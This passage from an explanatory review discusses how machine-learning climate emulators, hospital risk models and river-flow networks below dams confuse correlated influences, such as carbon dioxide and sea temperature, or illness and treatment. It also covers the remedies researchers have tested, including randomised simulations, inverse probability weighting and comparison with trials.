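Clark and colleagues repaired the fault in 2026 with new training data. They ran nine five-year simulations in SHiELD in which the sea warmed steadily by 1 K a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days:

carbon dioxide = 2ⁿ × X₀

The simulations set carbon dioxide to X₀ × 2ⁿ, with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. The central level X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration of 363 parts per million, with three simulations for each. Carbon dioxide could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times it, regardless of the sea temperature. The random number is in the exponent because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming. Each level lasted 30 days, which gives the stratosphere time to adjust.

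These simulations describe impossible conditions, since no real process could cut the planet's carbon dioxide to a quarter of its level in a day. They are useful because nothing about the sea can be inferred from the carbon dioxide level. In the invented example, a single month with S = 0 and C = 2 would be enough to eliminate both wrong rules. At SHiELD's usual speed, simulating all 45 years would take about four days.

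The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was trained on six of the nine simulations, along with 30 years of historical climate and 30 years of settled climates. This came to 90 simulated years, compared with about 132 for ACE2-SHiELD and 120 for ACE2-SOM. One year from each of the other three simulations was used to monitor training, and the remaining years were kept for testing.

The new emulator also had a different architecture and training objective, and a rule that forced it to conserve energy. To find out which change mattered, the researchers trained versions with and without the random simulations, and with and without the energy rule. When they left out the random simulations, they added more years of the other two kinds, so that every version trained on 90 simulated years.

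| Test | Older version | New design without random simulations | New design with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ frozen at 1979 level | Warms only about 0.3 K | Good near the surface, too cold in the stratosphere | Accurate |
| Seas 4 K warmer | Land cools | Somewhat better | Typical error of 0.22 K |
| CO₂ abruptly quadrupled | Jumps to the final climate | Slower, but wrong even after ten years | Accurate |

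The random simulations were decisive in the two harder tests. In versions without them, the energy rule slowed the jump after the quadrupling, but versions with them approximately conserved energy even without the rule. Each version was trained only twice, so smaller differences between versions could be due to chance.

The 0.22 K is the typical difference between the emulator and SHiELD across the globe, averaged over 2012–2020. It measures how well the emulator imitates SHiELD, so it doesn't include any error in SHiELD. There are no observations to check either model against when seas are 4 K warmer and carbon dioxide is unchanged.

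The repair also cannot be used on emulators that learn only from observations, such as ACE2-ERA5, because nobody can randomise the Earth's atmosphere. Clark and colleagues could make this repair because they already had a trusted physics-based model to experiment on.

*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) takes another approach. At each step, the researchers use a physics-based calculation to find how much extra heat the added carbon dioxide traps, then add that heat to ACE's prediction, so the network doesn't have to learn this effect. The method gave the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation when sea temperatures were fixed, but Clark and colleagues point out that it omits the rapid response of clouds and hasn't been shown to work in long simulations where the sea responds.

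ACE2S-SHiELD+ still has important limits. Its sea ice follows the same seasonal cycle however warm the planet gets, and its slab ocean has no changing currents. The researchers also ran it for 1,000 years in each of four steady climates. In one run, the water in the stratosphere almost vanished in year 506, and the planet then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. No input had changed, and the researchers have not found the cause.

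*ACE2-NEMO* (2026) couples ACE2 to a full-depth physical ocean model. This lets the ocean respond more realistically, but the coupled model uses ACE2-ERA5, which has the same trouble separating the effects of carbon dioxide from those of sea temperature.

### Several gases at once

Real emissions pathways also include methane, nitrous oxide and aerosol particles, and an emulator could confuse the effects of each with those of carbon dioxide. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues, 2026) describes ArchesClimate-SSP, an emulator that takes all of these and ozone as inputs and calculates the sea temperature itself. It learned from a French climate model's runs of several standard scenarios.

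To test whether an emulator had learned each input's effect, researchers reset one gas at a time to its pre-industrial level. Resetting carbon dioxide lowered the predicted global temperature at the end of the century by 2.0 K, instead of the expected 1.5 K. Resetting nitrous oxide also lowered it by 2.0 K, instead of the expected 0.2 K. The two gases rise together in the scenarios, so the emulator attributed warming caused by carbon dioxide to nitrous oxide.

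Clyne and colleagues had tried to prevent this by hiding inputs at random during training, but the nitrous oxide effect was still about nine times too large, compared with about twelve times without this method. Hiding an input does not show what happens when it takes a different value. The researchers conclude that they need new simulations in which nitrous oxide changes alone.

Carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide rise together because the societies in the scenarios emit more of both, not because one gas causes the other to rise. The emulator's answer therefore depends on an assumption about how people behave, which would fail if governments cut one gas and not the other. This is at most a very limited implicit model of behaviour, since it contains nothing about why anyone burns coal or spreads fertiliser.

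ArchesClimate-SSP also jumped almost to its final temperature when carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled. A version with the same architecture, trained to make a single best prediction instead of a range of possible ones, warmed gradually by 3.5 K. Clyne and colleagues therefore suspect that the training objective caused the jump. The objective can't fully explain such jumps, because ACE2S-SHiELD+ has one similar to ArchesClimate-SSP's and doesn't jump.

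### Emulators that start from global temperature

Another group of emulators avoids the problem by not taking gases as inputs. The user supplies the average temperature of the planet, and the emulator fills in the regional climate. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, state the assumption behind this design:

p(regional climate | all radiative forcing so far) ≈ p(regional climate | global temperature now)

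The emulator produces monthly maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. A separate simple climate model must first convert emissions into global temperature, which such models do fairly reliably.

Bouabid and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption leaves out which substances caused the warming, where people emitted them, and how the climate reached its present temperature. For example, the emulator produces the same maps for a planet warming past 2°C as for one that has cooled back to 2°C, although the first planet's oceans have had less time to warm. It also can't show how cleaner air over Asia would affect the monsoon, except through the change in global temperature. Its designers trained it on a low and a very high scenario, and it did well on two in between, but they don't expect it to work outside that range.

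One would expect a temperature-based emulator to struggle most when temperatures peak and then fall. Clyne and colleagues compared their emulator, ArchesClimate-SSP, with the temperature-based MESMER-M on such a scenario. The typical error over land was 0.97 K for ArchesClimate-SSP and 1.10 K for MESMER-M. On a scenario without the same overshoot, the errors were 0.98 K and 0.94 K, respectively. This is weak evidence for the expectation, because retraining ArchesClimate-SSP from a different random start can change its error by about 22%. MESMER-M also had an advantage in both tests, since it received the correct global temperature for every year.

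*DiffESM* (Bassetti, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) starts even further from emissions, because its input is a month's average temperature or rainfall, which another emulator has to supply. It turns that average into plausible daily weather, which is useful for counting heatwaves or dry spells.

*GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A simple physical model called MAGICC turns an emissions pathway into global temperature, the rate at which the planet is absorbing heat, and separate figures for the forcing from greenhouse gases, aerosols, ozone, volcanoes and the sun. A neural network then turns these into monthly maps of ten variables. MAGICC calculates how strongly each gas warms the planet, so the network doesn't have to learn this from scenarios in which the gases rose together. The network's training data also include simulations in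 which only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural influences changed.

Because the emulator takes forcings as separate inputs, users can simulate a world without human emissions. In Meinshausen and colleagues' median estimates, a drought as severe as Iran's in 2025 had a 29% chance of occurring with human influence on the climate and a 0% chance without it. They have not tested the emulator on large changes in aerosols or on schemes to dim sunlight, which lie outside its training data.

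The choice of input therefore decides which questions about emissions an emulator can answer:

| What the user supplies | Example | Suitable question | Unsuitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea temperature and CO₂ | ACE2-SHiELD | What weather goes with the seas of the past 80 years? | What would more CO₂ do to the seas? |
| CO₂ | ACE2S-SHiELD+ with a slab ocean | How would the atmosphere respond to a sudden or gradual rise in CO₂? | What would cutting methane achieve? |
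| Several gases and aerosols | ArchesClimate-SSP | What would a scenario with a familiar mix of gases bring? | What would cutting nitrous oxide alone achieve? |
| Global temperature | Bouabid and colleagues' emulator | What would 2°C of warming mean for rainfall in Spain? | Does it matter which pollutants caused the warming? |
| Emissions, through a simple climate model | GCMagicc | What would a new set of national pledges mean for each region? | What would dimming the sun do? |

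A government considering limits on fertiliser, a major source of nitrous oxide, would currently learn more from a simple climate model than from ArchesClimate-SSP, which would overestimate the benefit about tenfold.

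## Hospital risk models trained on treated patients

A hospital risk model estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, such as death, from the medical record. Nearly all the patients in its training data received some treatment, so their outcomes reflect both the illness and the care. A doctor deciding on a treatment needs to separate these two effects. Climate emulators failed to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature because physics made the two rise together. In hospital records, treatment and illness are correlated because doctors choose treatments to suit their patients.

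### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this care lowered their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had relied on the prediction and treated them at home, they would have lost the care that protected them.

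The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but had no way to find other patterns of the same kind, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women, who might also have received especially intensive care.

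Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. It learned the same pattern for asthma and predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no result for a common blood test, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

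An expert can delete the asthma term, but then asthma has no effect on the predicted risk, while Caruana and colleagues say that it greatly raises the risk for patients who stay out of hospital. The expert can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but has to get the size of that correction from outside the model.

### Four meanings of a patient's risk

A hypothetical example shows how much the answer depends on the question. A hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 400 with severe cases and 600 with mild ones. Doctors send most of the severe cases to intensive care and most of the mild ones to an ordinary ward.

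| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, intensive care | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Severe, ordinary ward | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, intensive care | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Mild, ordinary ward | 540 | 54 | 10% |

Assume that severity is the only thing the doctors consider. The risk of death for a patient who has just arrived, and whose severity is still unknown, could then be any of these:

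| Question | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under usual care | 157 / 1,000 | 15.7% |
| Risk among those who received intensive care | 63 / 360 | 17.5% |
| Risk if treated (everyone receives intensive care) | 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% | 11% |
| Risk if untreated (nobody receives it) | 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% | 22% |

Intensive care halves the risk of death, but patients who received it died more often than those on the ordinary ward (17.5% against 14.7%) because they were more seriously ill. The 17.5% comes from conditioning on treatment. The 11% risk with intensive care and the 22% risk without it come from intervening on treatment, and medical statisticians call such estimates predictions under intervention.

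The pneumonia models predicted risk under usual care. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend such models against the charge that any prediction model without a causal basis is futile or harmful. They argue that these models are meant to predict an outcome, not to establish what would change it. This defence is good when a manager uses the 15.7% to plan staffing, but poor when a doctor uses it to decide who can do without intensive care.

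van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show that the question matters just as much when treatment starts after the prediction. They also distinguish risk under usual care from untreated risk, and add two quantities that depend on when treatment begins. They illustrate all four with 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the estimates for the next ten years were:

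| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of dying if nobody received transplants | 59–62% |
| Chance of dying if transplants remain as available as in recent years | 43% |
| Chance of dying before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Chance of being alive without having had a transplant | 5% |

The model used only age and type of dialysis, so it is not suitable for real patients. But published models often leave unclear how they account for transplants. A review of 16 models that predict deaths on dialysis found that five ended follow-up at transplantation, with no explanation of how this changed the meaning of the risk. Another five included no mention of transplants.

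Confusing these questions can lead to too little treatment. QRISK3, which predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years, was built from data on people who were not taking statins at the start, but some began taking them later. Suppose a group of patients has an 11% risk without statins and a 7% risk with them, and half of the group starts taking them. The model will predict 9%. If doctors prescribe statins only above 10%, they will wrongly withhold them from this group, whose untreated risk is 11%.

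*Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that doctors who use risk scores to decide on treatment implicitly read them as the patient's risk without treatment. The paper favours correcting the scores with estimates of the drug's effect from clinical trials. If a trial shows that the drug reduces risk by 4/11, and the patients who took it were otherwise similar to those who did not, an analyst can work back from a score of 9% to an untreated risk of 11%.

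### Estimating risk under a treatment from records

Van Geloven and colleagues give three assumptions for estimating untreated risk from records, and estimating treated risk requires similar ones. Two of the three match conditions that Liu and colleagues set out for any intervening answer: exchangeability (no unmeasured confounders) and positivity (some patients of every kind received the treatment and some did not). Positivity fails if, say, doctors treat everyone with a certain condition within a year, because the records then contain no data on how such patients fare untreated after that. The third assumption, consistency, is that a patient's untreated risk would be the same if the treatment did not exist. This fails if patients change how they live once they know they won't get a transplant.

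If these assumptions hold, an analyst can use inverse probability weighting, which counts each patient in proportion to how unlikely their treatment was:

weight = 1 / p(treatment received | patient's condition)

In the invented hospital, severe cases had a 75% chance of intensive care and mild cases had a 10% chance. For the patients who received it, the calculation is:

| Condition | Patients | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
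|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 | 400 | 80 |
| Mild | 60 | 1 / 0.10 = 10 | 600 | 30 |

The weighted group has the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole hospital, and its death rate is 110 / 1,000, or 11%. For patients on the ordinary ward, the weights are 1 / 0.25 = 4 for severe cases and 1 / 0.90 = 1.11 for mild ones. Weighted deaths are then 160 + 60 = 220 out of 1,000, or 22%. Both death rates match the correct answers above.

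Large weights make the estimate sensitive to individual patients. Each of the three deaths among mild cases in intensive care counts as ten, so one more death would have raised the estimate from 11% to 12%. If doctors had sent only 1% of mild cases to intensive care, each death among them would count as 100.

The method requires an explicit model of how doctors choose. Here the model consists of two numbers, 75% and 10%, but for real records an analyst has to estimate the probability of treatment from everything that influenced the doctors. The gritting predictor learned this kind of decision rule implicitly. Here the analyst estimates the rule to cancel its effect, and can discard it once the risk model has been trained.

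Averaging over severity, as in the table of four questions, gives the same answers without modelling the doctors' decisions, but the analyst must correctly model how deaths depend on severity and treatment. Both methods require the record to include severity.

If the record omits severity, severity becomes a hidden confounder. The analyst would know only that 36% of patients received intensive care, and so would give every patient in intensive care the same weight. The estimated risk of death would be 17.5% with intensive care and 14.7% without, so intensive care would appear to increase the risk. Doctors notice many things that a record may leave out, such as how frail a patient looks, so analysts can rarely be sure that they have measured every confounder.

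Treatment decisions also change as patients get better or worse. In the dialysis example, van Geloven and colleagues used other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, measured every six months, to estimate each patient's chance of a transplant over time. Multiplying the chances of remaining without a transplant in each period gives the chance that a patient is still waiting at the end. If those chances are 90%, 80% and 50% over three periods, the result is 36%, so the patient's weight is 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

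Van Geloven and colleagues estimated the risk without transplants in four ways, two with weights and two without, and the results ranged from 59% to 62%. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because all four would be too high if surgeons preferred patients who were healthier in ways the measurements missed.

### Doctors' judgement as a hidden signal

Doctors' decisions can also help a model predict outcomes, because they reflect what the doctors have noticed. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test, whatever its result, was associated with survival about three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race.

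They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. One or both improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was more informative than the result for 118 of these (68%). White blood cell counts show why:

| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
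| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at 4 am is a bad sign even when the result is normal. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models with one kind of test at a time, and a model with a full medical history might gain less from the timing. The levels of some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test doesn't only reflect what doctors think.

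Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could do with no test results at all. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The model received basic facts about the patient and hospital, plus a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day, such as scans, blood tests and drugs. They compared its AUC with published results for models that used full medical records:

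| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Models using only first-day charges achieved between 78% and 89% of the improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5, that models using full records achieved. They did so even though a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm had only half an hour of first-day charges. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models with full records may largely be relying on doctors' own judgments. For instance, if a doctor orders a test for a heart attack and the result is normal, such a model might still report a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

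The comparison does not prove this, because the full-record models came from two other hospitals and two models can be similarly accurate for different reasons. It does show that a model can reach a high AUC without any direct measurement of the patient's body, so a high AUC is poor evidence that a model has detected something the doctor missed.

An X-ray can contain traces of hospital decisions. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system, which detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same image features, the researchers could also identify the scanner model almost perfectly and could often tell whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority (AUC 0.79).

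To find out whether the network relied on such clues, they built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike:

| Patients with and without fractures matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner, department, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

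With full matching, the network did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles them, but very little about what a fracture looks like. A radiologist who already knows that a patient is elderly and has fallen would count that evidence twice by adding the network's score.

This outcome is avoidable. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian hip fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model was trained on more fractures, with better labels and close-up images of the hip joint at a much higher resolution. The Australian data had fewer hospital details to match on, so the test was less strict, but it would probably still have revealed a drop from 0.99 to chance. The New York network was trained on only 572 fractures and heavily shrunken images, which may have made the indirect clues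 the easiest thing to learn.

Some developers now check for this signal themselves. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. Matching and similar checks examine a model's predictions, while other methods test a network's internal state directly.

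These models contain an implicit model of human behaviour, but it can be very crude. A model can learn that blood tests at 4 am are a bad sign without representing why doctors order them. If the hospital began testing every inpatient at 4 am, the model would overestimate the risk for many healthy people, even though the disease had not changed.

### Accurate models that make care worse

A model can also change the decisions it learned from. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds an accurate model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but also respond better to radiotherapy, so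 the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

Some invented numbers show why the usual checks would miss this. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the hospital used to treat all of them:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Alive at six months, only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

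Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises. This is because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than other patients, and the policy widened that gap. An AUC can also fall because a model is useful. If doctors give extra care to patients with high predicted risk, fewer of them die and the predictions look worse, just as Australian price warnings looked like false alarms after companies responded to them.

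A calibration check compares predicted survival rates with actual ones. In the cancer example, it would detect the change, because only 30% of patients with a predicted 50% chance now survive, but it would not show whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simplified hospital that previously treated everyone or no one and now decides by a single yes-or-no feature. They prove that a model can stay well calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment makes no difference, so a useful model must lose its calibration.

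*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a mistake could persist. Suppose a hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and a model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure. Using the model then causes positivity to fail, because these patients stop receiving the treatment, and more of them die. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because no such patient will have received the improved treatment.

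Both examples are hypothetical, and evidence from real hospitals is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose introduction was followed by lower mortality. Another, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Because that model was inaccurate, its failure does not show how often accurate models cause harm.

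Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other care providers have access to the model, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is less reliable because other things may have changed at the same time. The randomized trial measures the combined effect of the model and doctors' responses to it, so nobody has to predict whether doctors will follow its advice.

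### Checking predictions against randomised trials

A randomised trial can also test whether a model trained on records correctly estimates a treatment's effect. Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*, did this for thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot from an artery in the brain. They trained a model on the records of 1,275 stroke patients from five European centres. It predicted recovery from age, earlier disability, stroke severity and treatment. They then entered the details of the 500 patients in MR CLEAN, a randomised trial, and set the treatment to each option in turn.

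The table shows the share of patients with little or no disability after three months:

| | Without thrombectomy | With thrombectomy | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,803 patients in the records | 60.7% | 52.6% | −8.1 |
| The 1,275 with more severe strokes | 39.6% | 47.6% | +8.0 |
| Model's prediction for the trial patients | 38.3% | 49.1% | +10.8 |
| Result of the trial | 19.1% | 32.6% | +13.5 |

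The predicted benefit was close to the trial's result, which had a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 21.9 points. This is a lenient test, because the unadjusted difference of 8.0 points also falls within that interval. A version of the model trained on all 1,803 patients is better evidence. Thrombectomy looks harmful in those patients' records because doctors used it for the worst strokes, but the model's estimate of the benefit was still within the trial's interval.

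The model's predicted chances of recovery were much too high. For patients without thrombectomy, they were twice the actual rate, though Herzog and colleagues call them slightly over-optimistic. They suggest the predictions were off because the patients in the records differed too much from those in the trial. The model could help a doctor decide whether to recommend thrombectomy, but would give the patient a misleading idea of their chances. It also assumed that treatment shifts everyone's odds of recovery by the same amount, so it could not have shown thrombectomy helping some patients and harming others.

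Generative models of patient records let users ask about many more treatments. These models produce a plausible future for a patient one event at a time, and a user can insert a drug into the record to see what the model predicts next. *TWICE* (2026), which describes such a model for intensive care, warns that a treatment can be mistaken for a sign of the illness. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is low and not recovering. A model that lacks the reason a patient received the drug may therefore predict that giving it makes the patient worse.

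A negative control, a treatment that should have no effect on the outcome, can detect this. If inserting an inert drug changes the predicted future, the model must be using the prescription as evidence about the patient. *TWICE* tests its model with an inert drug and with pairs of drugs with opposite effects, and also imitates two trials, one of which had found no benefit. It reports that an earlier model, FlatASCEND, got the direction of most drug effects right but failed a negative control. Another model, HealthFormer, has been compared with 41 published trial results.

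Not every developer thinks these models are ready for treatment questions. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulates what would follow if certain facts about COVID-19 patients were different, but it does not vary the choice of medication because of unsolved methodological problems. It also notes that researchers have no widely accepted way to evaluate simulated treatment choices.

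Checking predictions without a trial is difficult because each patient's record shows only the outcome under the treatment that patient received. An analyst can weight the patients who happened to follow a given treatment plan, but this check depends on the same kind of assumptions as the predictions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its data supported neither positivity nor exchangeability for such a check. It instead evaluates its predictions by assuming that the estimated treatment effects are correct, and acknowledges that this circularity remains difficult to avoid.

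People who volunteer for trials may differ from the patients a hospital usually sees, as the gap in the stroke predictions suggests. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* therefore combines a trial with records of patients who meet the same entry criteria. The trial provides outcomes under treatments that doctors did not choose, and the records describe the patients the predictions need to fit.

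## River flow models below dams

Dam operators' habits can enter a river model much as doctors' habits enter a hospital risk model. Flow below a dam depends on the weather and on how much water the operator releases. Operators also consider the weather when they choose a release, so a model trained only on weather and flow may learn the operator's habits. This is easier to check for rivers than for patients because water is conserved, so if an operator releases an extra million cubic metres, that water has to go somewhere downstream.

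A dam operator decides how much water to release, so it makes sense for the operator's river flow model to take the release as a scenario input. A flood forecaster in a town downstream doesn't control the release and has to predict it or ask the operator.

### Storage, networks and scores

If one ignores evaporation and leaks, a reservoir follows a simple water balance:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release

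A reservoir that holds 50 million cubic metres today, receives 3 million and releases 2 million will hold 51 million tomorrow. Flow at a gauge below the dam is the release plus whatever side streams add on the way. Anyone who knows the storage on two successive days and the inflow between them can also work out the release.

Many hydrologists now predict river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). This is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it processes a sequence one day at a time and carries information forward. It keeps that information in a list of numbers called the cell state, which it updates every day:

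new cell state = f × old cell state + i × new information

The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the day's inputs and its own previous output. If f is 0.95 and the network adds nothing new, a value of 10 in the cell state falls to 9.5 the next day, much as wet ground slowly drains. Training only compares predicted flow with observed flow, so the cell state can come to hold anything that helps predict flow, possibly including how full a reservoir is.

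Hydrologists usually score the predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

On the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), a perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. If the flows on three days were 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions were 3, 4 and 5, the NSE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, where 2 is the sum of the squared errors and 8 is the sum of the squared differences between the flows and their average. Because the errors are squared, those during floods count most. Where a dam keeps the flow almost constant, the denominator is tiny, so even a modest error can push the score far below zero.

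### Models with and without dam data

In the United States, a network trained only on rivers with little human influence performed poorly on other rivers, while one trained on all of them reached a median NSE of 0.74. When networks were trained on all rivers, the best median scores were 0.72 for rivers without dams, 0.79 where reservoirs hold up to about a month of average flow, and 0.64 where they hold more. Networks trained on only one of these groups failed badly on the others. A small reservoir delays water for a few weeks at most, so a network can model it as another slowly draining store, like the soil. Large reservoirs give operators more freedom over when to release the water.

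A comparison in Britain controlled more carefully for other differences between rivers. Ruparell, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Do reservoir-influenced gauges need explicit consideration in machine learning models?*, paired 153 gauges below reservoirs with 153 nearby gauges that had none upstream. The two groups were similar in rainfall, soil, land cover and catchment area. Every network received the weather and fixed facts about each catchment, such as the number and capacity of its reservoirs, but no storage levels or releases. The researchers tested the networks on rivers left out of training:

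| Rivers used for training | Median NSE below reservoirs | Median NSE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with reservoirs | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Only those without | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Fixed facts about dams help the network only if its training data included dams. The network trained without dams typically overestimated flow below reservoirs by the equivalent of 0.16 millimetres of water a day across the catchment.

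Records of actual releases should help more, but operators often don't publish them. Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, tried a substitute in southern Africa, where the Limpopo basin has at least 345 dams. At a gauge just below Hartbeespoort Dam in South Africa, they added a satellite-based estimate of how far the reservoir was below its maximum level. They compared three sets of inputs:

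| Inputs | NSE, trained on 53 stations | NSE, trained on this station |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.006 | 0.313 |
| Weather and reservoir level | Not tested | 0.416 |
| Other weather data and fixed catchment facts | 0.264 | 0.383 |

Adding the reservoir level as an input raised the NSE by 0.103. Tlhomole and colleagues call this input dam release data, but it indicates how much water is stored rather than how much is released. The network could infer releases from changes in the level only if it also estimated the inflow from the weather.

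The 0.383 in the last row is a reason for caution about the size of the gain. Catchment facts never change at a single station, so a network trained on one station cannot learn anything from them. The improvement from 0.313 to 0.383 must come from the different weather data or from chance, and it is two-thirds as large as the improvement from adding the reservoir level.

### How much the networks learned about operators

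Ruparell and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can use weather and fixed attributes to implicitly learn how reservoirs operate. Their results are better evidence that the networks learned how reservoirs of a given kind usually affect a river's flow. For example, the networks trained on dammed rivers relied heavily on the share of the catchment that drains through reservoirs, which describes the engineering rather than anyone's decisions.

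All the water in the catchment of Lake Vyrnwy in Wales drains through one reservoir, which can hold about 40% of a year's rainfall. The river below it is almost dry for most of the year, with short, sharp releases. Every network failed there, with NSEs from −4.4 to −15.7, and none predicted when the releases would happen. On the Gwyrfai, also in Wales, reservoirs can hold only 2% of a year's rainfall, and most of the networks had NSEs above 0.9.

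In the public discussion of *Do reservoir-influenced gauges need explicit consideration in machine learning models?*, the reviewer Saskia Salwey pointed out that she and her co-authors had raised the NSE at Vyrnwy from −1.23 to 0.28 by adding simple operating rules to a conventional model. These scores may cover different dates from the networks' scores, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Ruparell replied that the networks have trouble working out exact release criteria but can learn roughly how much a reservoir controls the variation in flow. The networks also received no calendar information, which made it harder for them to learn operating habits tied to working days or seasonal demand.

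Ruparell also described a river where training on dammed rivers helped a great deal. On the Spey at Boat of Garten in Scotland, the network trained only on dammed rivers scored 0.77, and the one trained only on undammed rivers scored −1.22. All the others, including the one trained on both, scored between 0.15 and 0.45. Pooling the data worked well on average but lost much of the benefit on this river. Another commenter, Jesús Casado Rodríguez, doubted that results from Britain would hold in dry regions, where dams control rivers more strongly, and Ruparell agreed to limit the claim to humid climates.

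Networks can learn much more about operators when given the information that operators use. Yu, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *PLSTM-Reg v1.0*, trained an LSTM to predict releases at 256 large US reservoirs from inflow, storage, weather, the day of the year and 21 fixed attributes. They scored it with the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines errors in timing, variability and average; a perfect score is 1. At reservoirs left out of training, the network predicted the next day's release with a median KGE of 0.95. Networks trained on a single reservoir's history scored 0.83 in later years.

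Operators' habits therefore transfer from one dam to another, at least within the United States. Yu and colleagues suggest that training a network on many dams gives it examples of how operators respond to droughts and floods that a single dam's records may not contain. For instance, the network learned to reproduce how operators held water back during a flood peak and released it afterwards.

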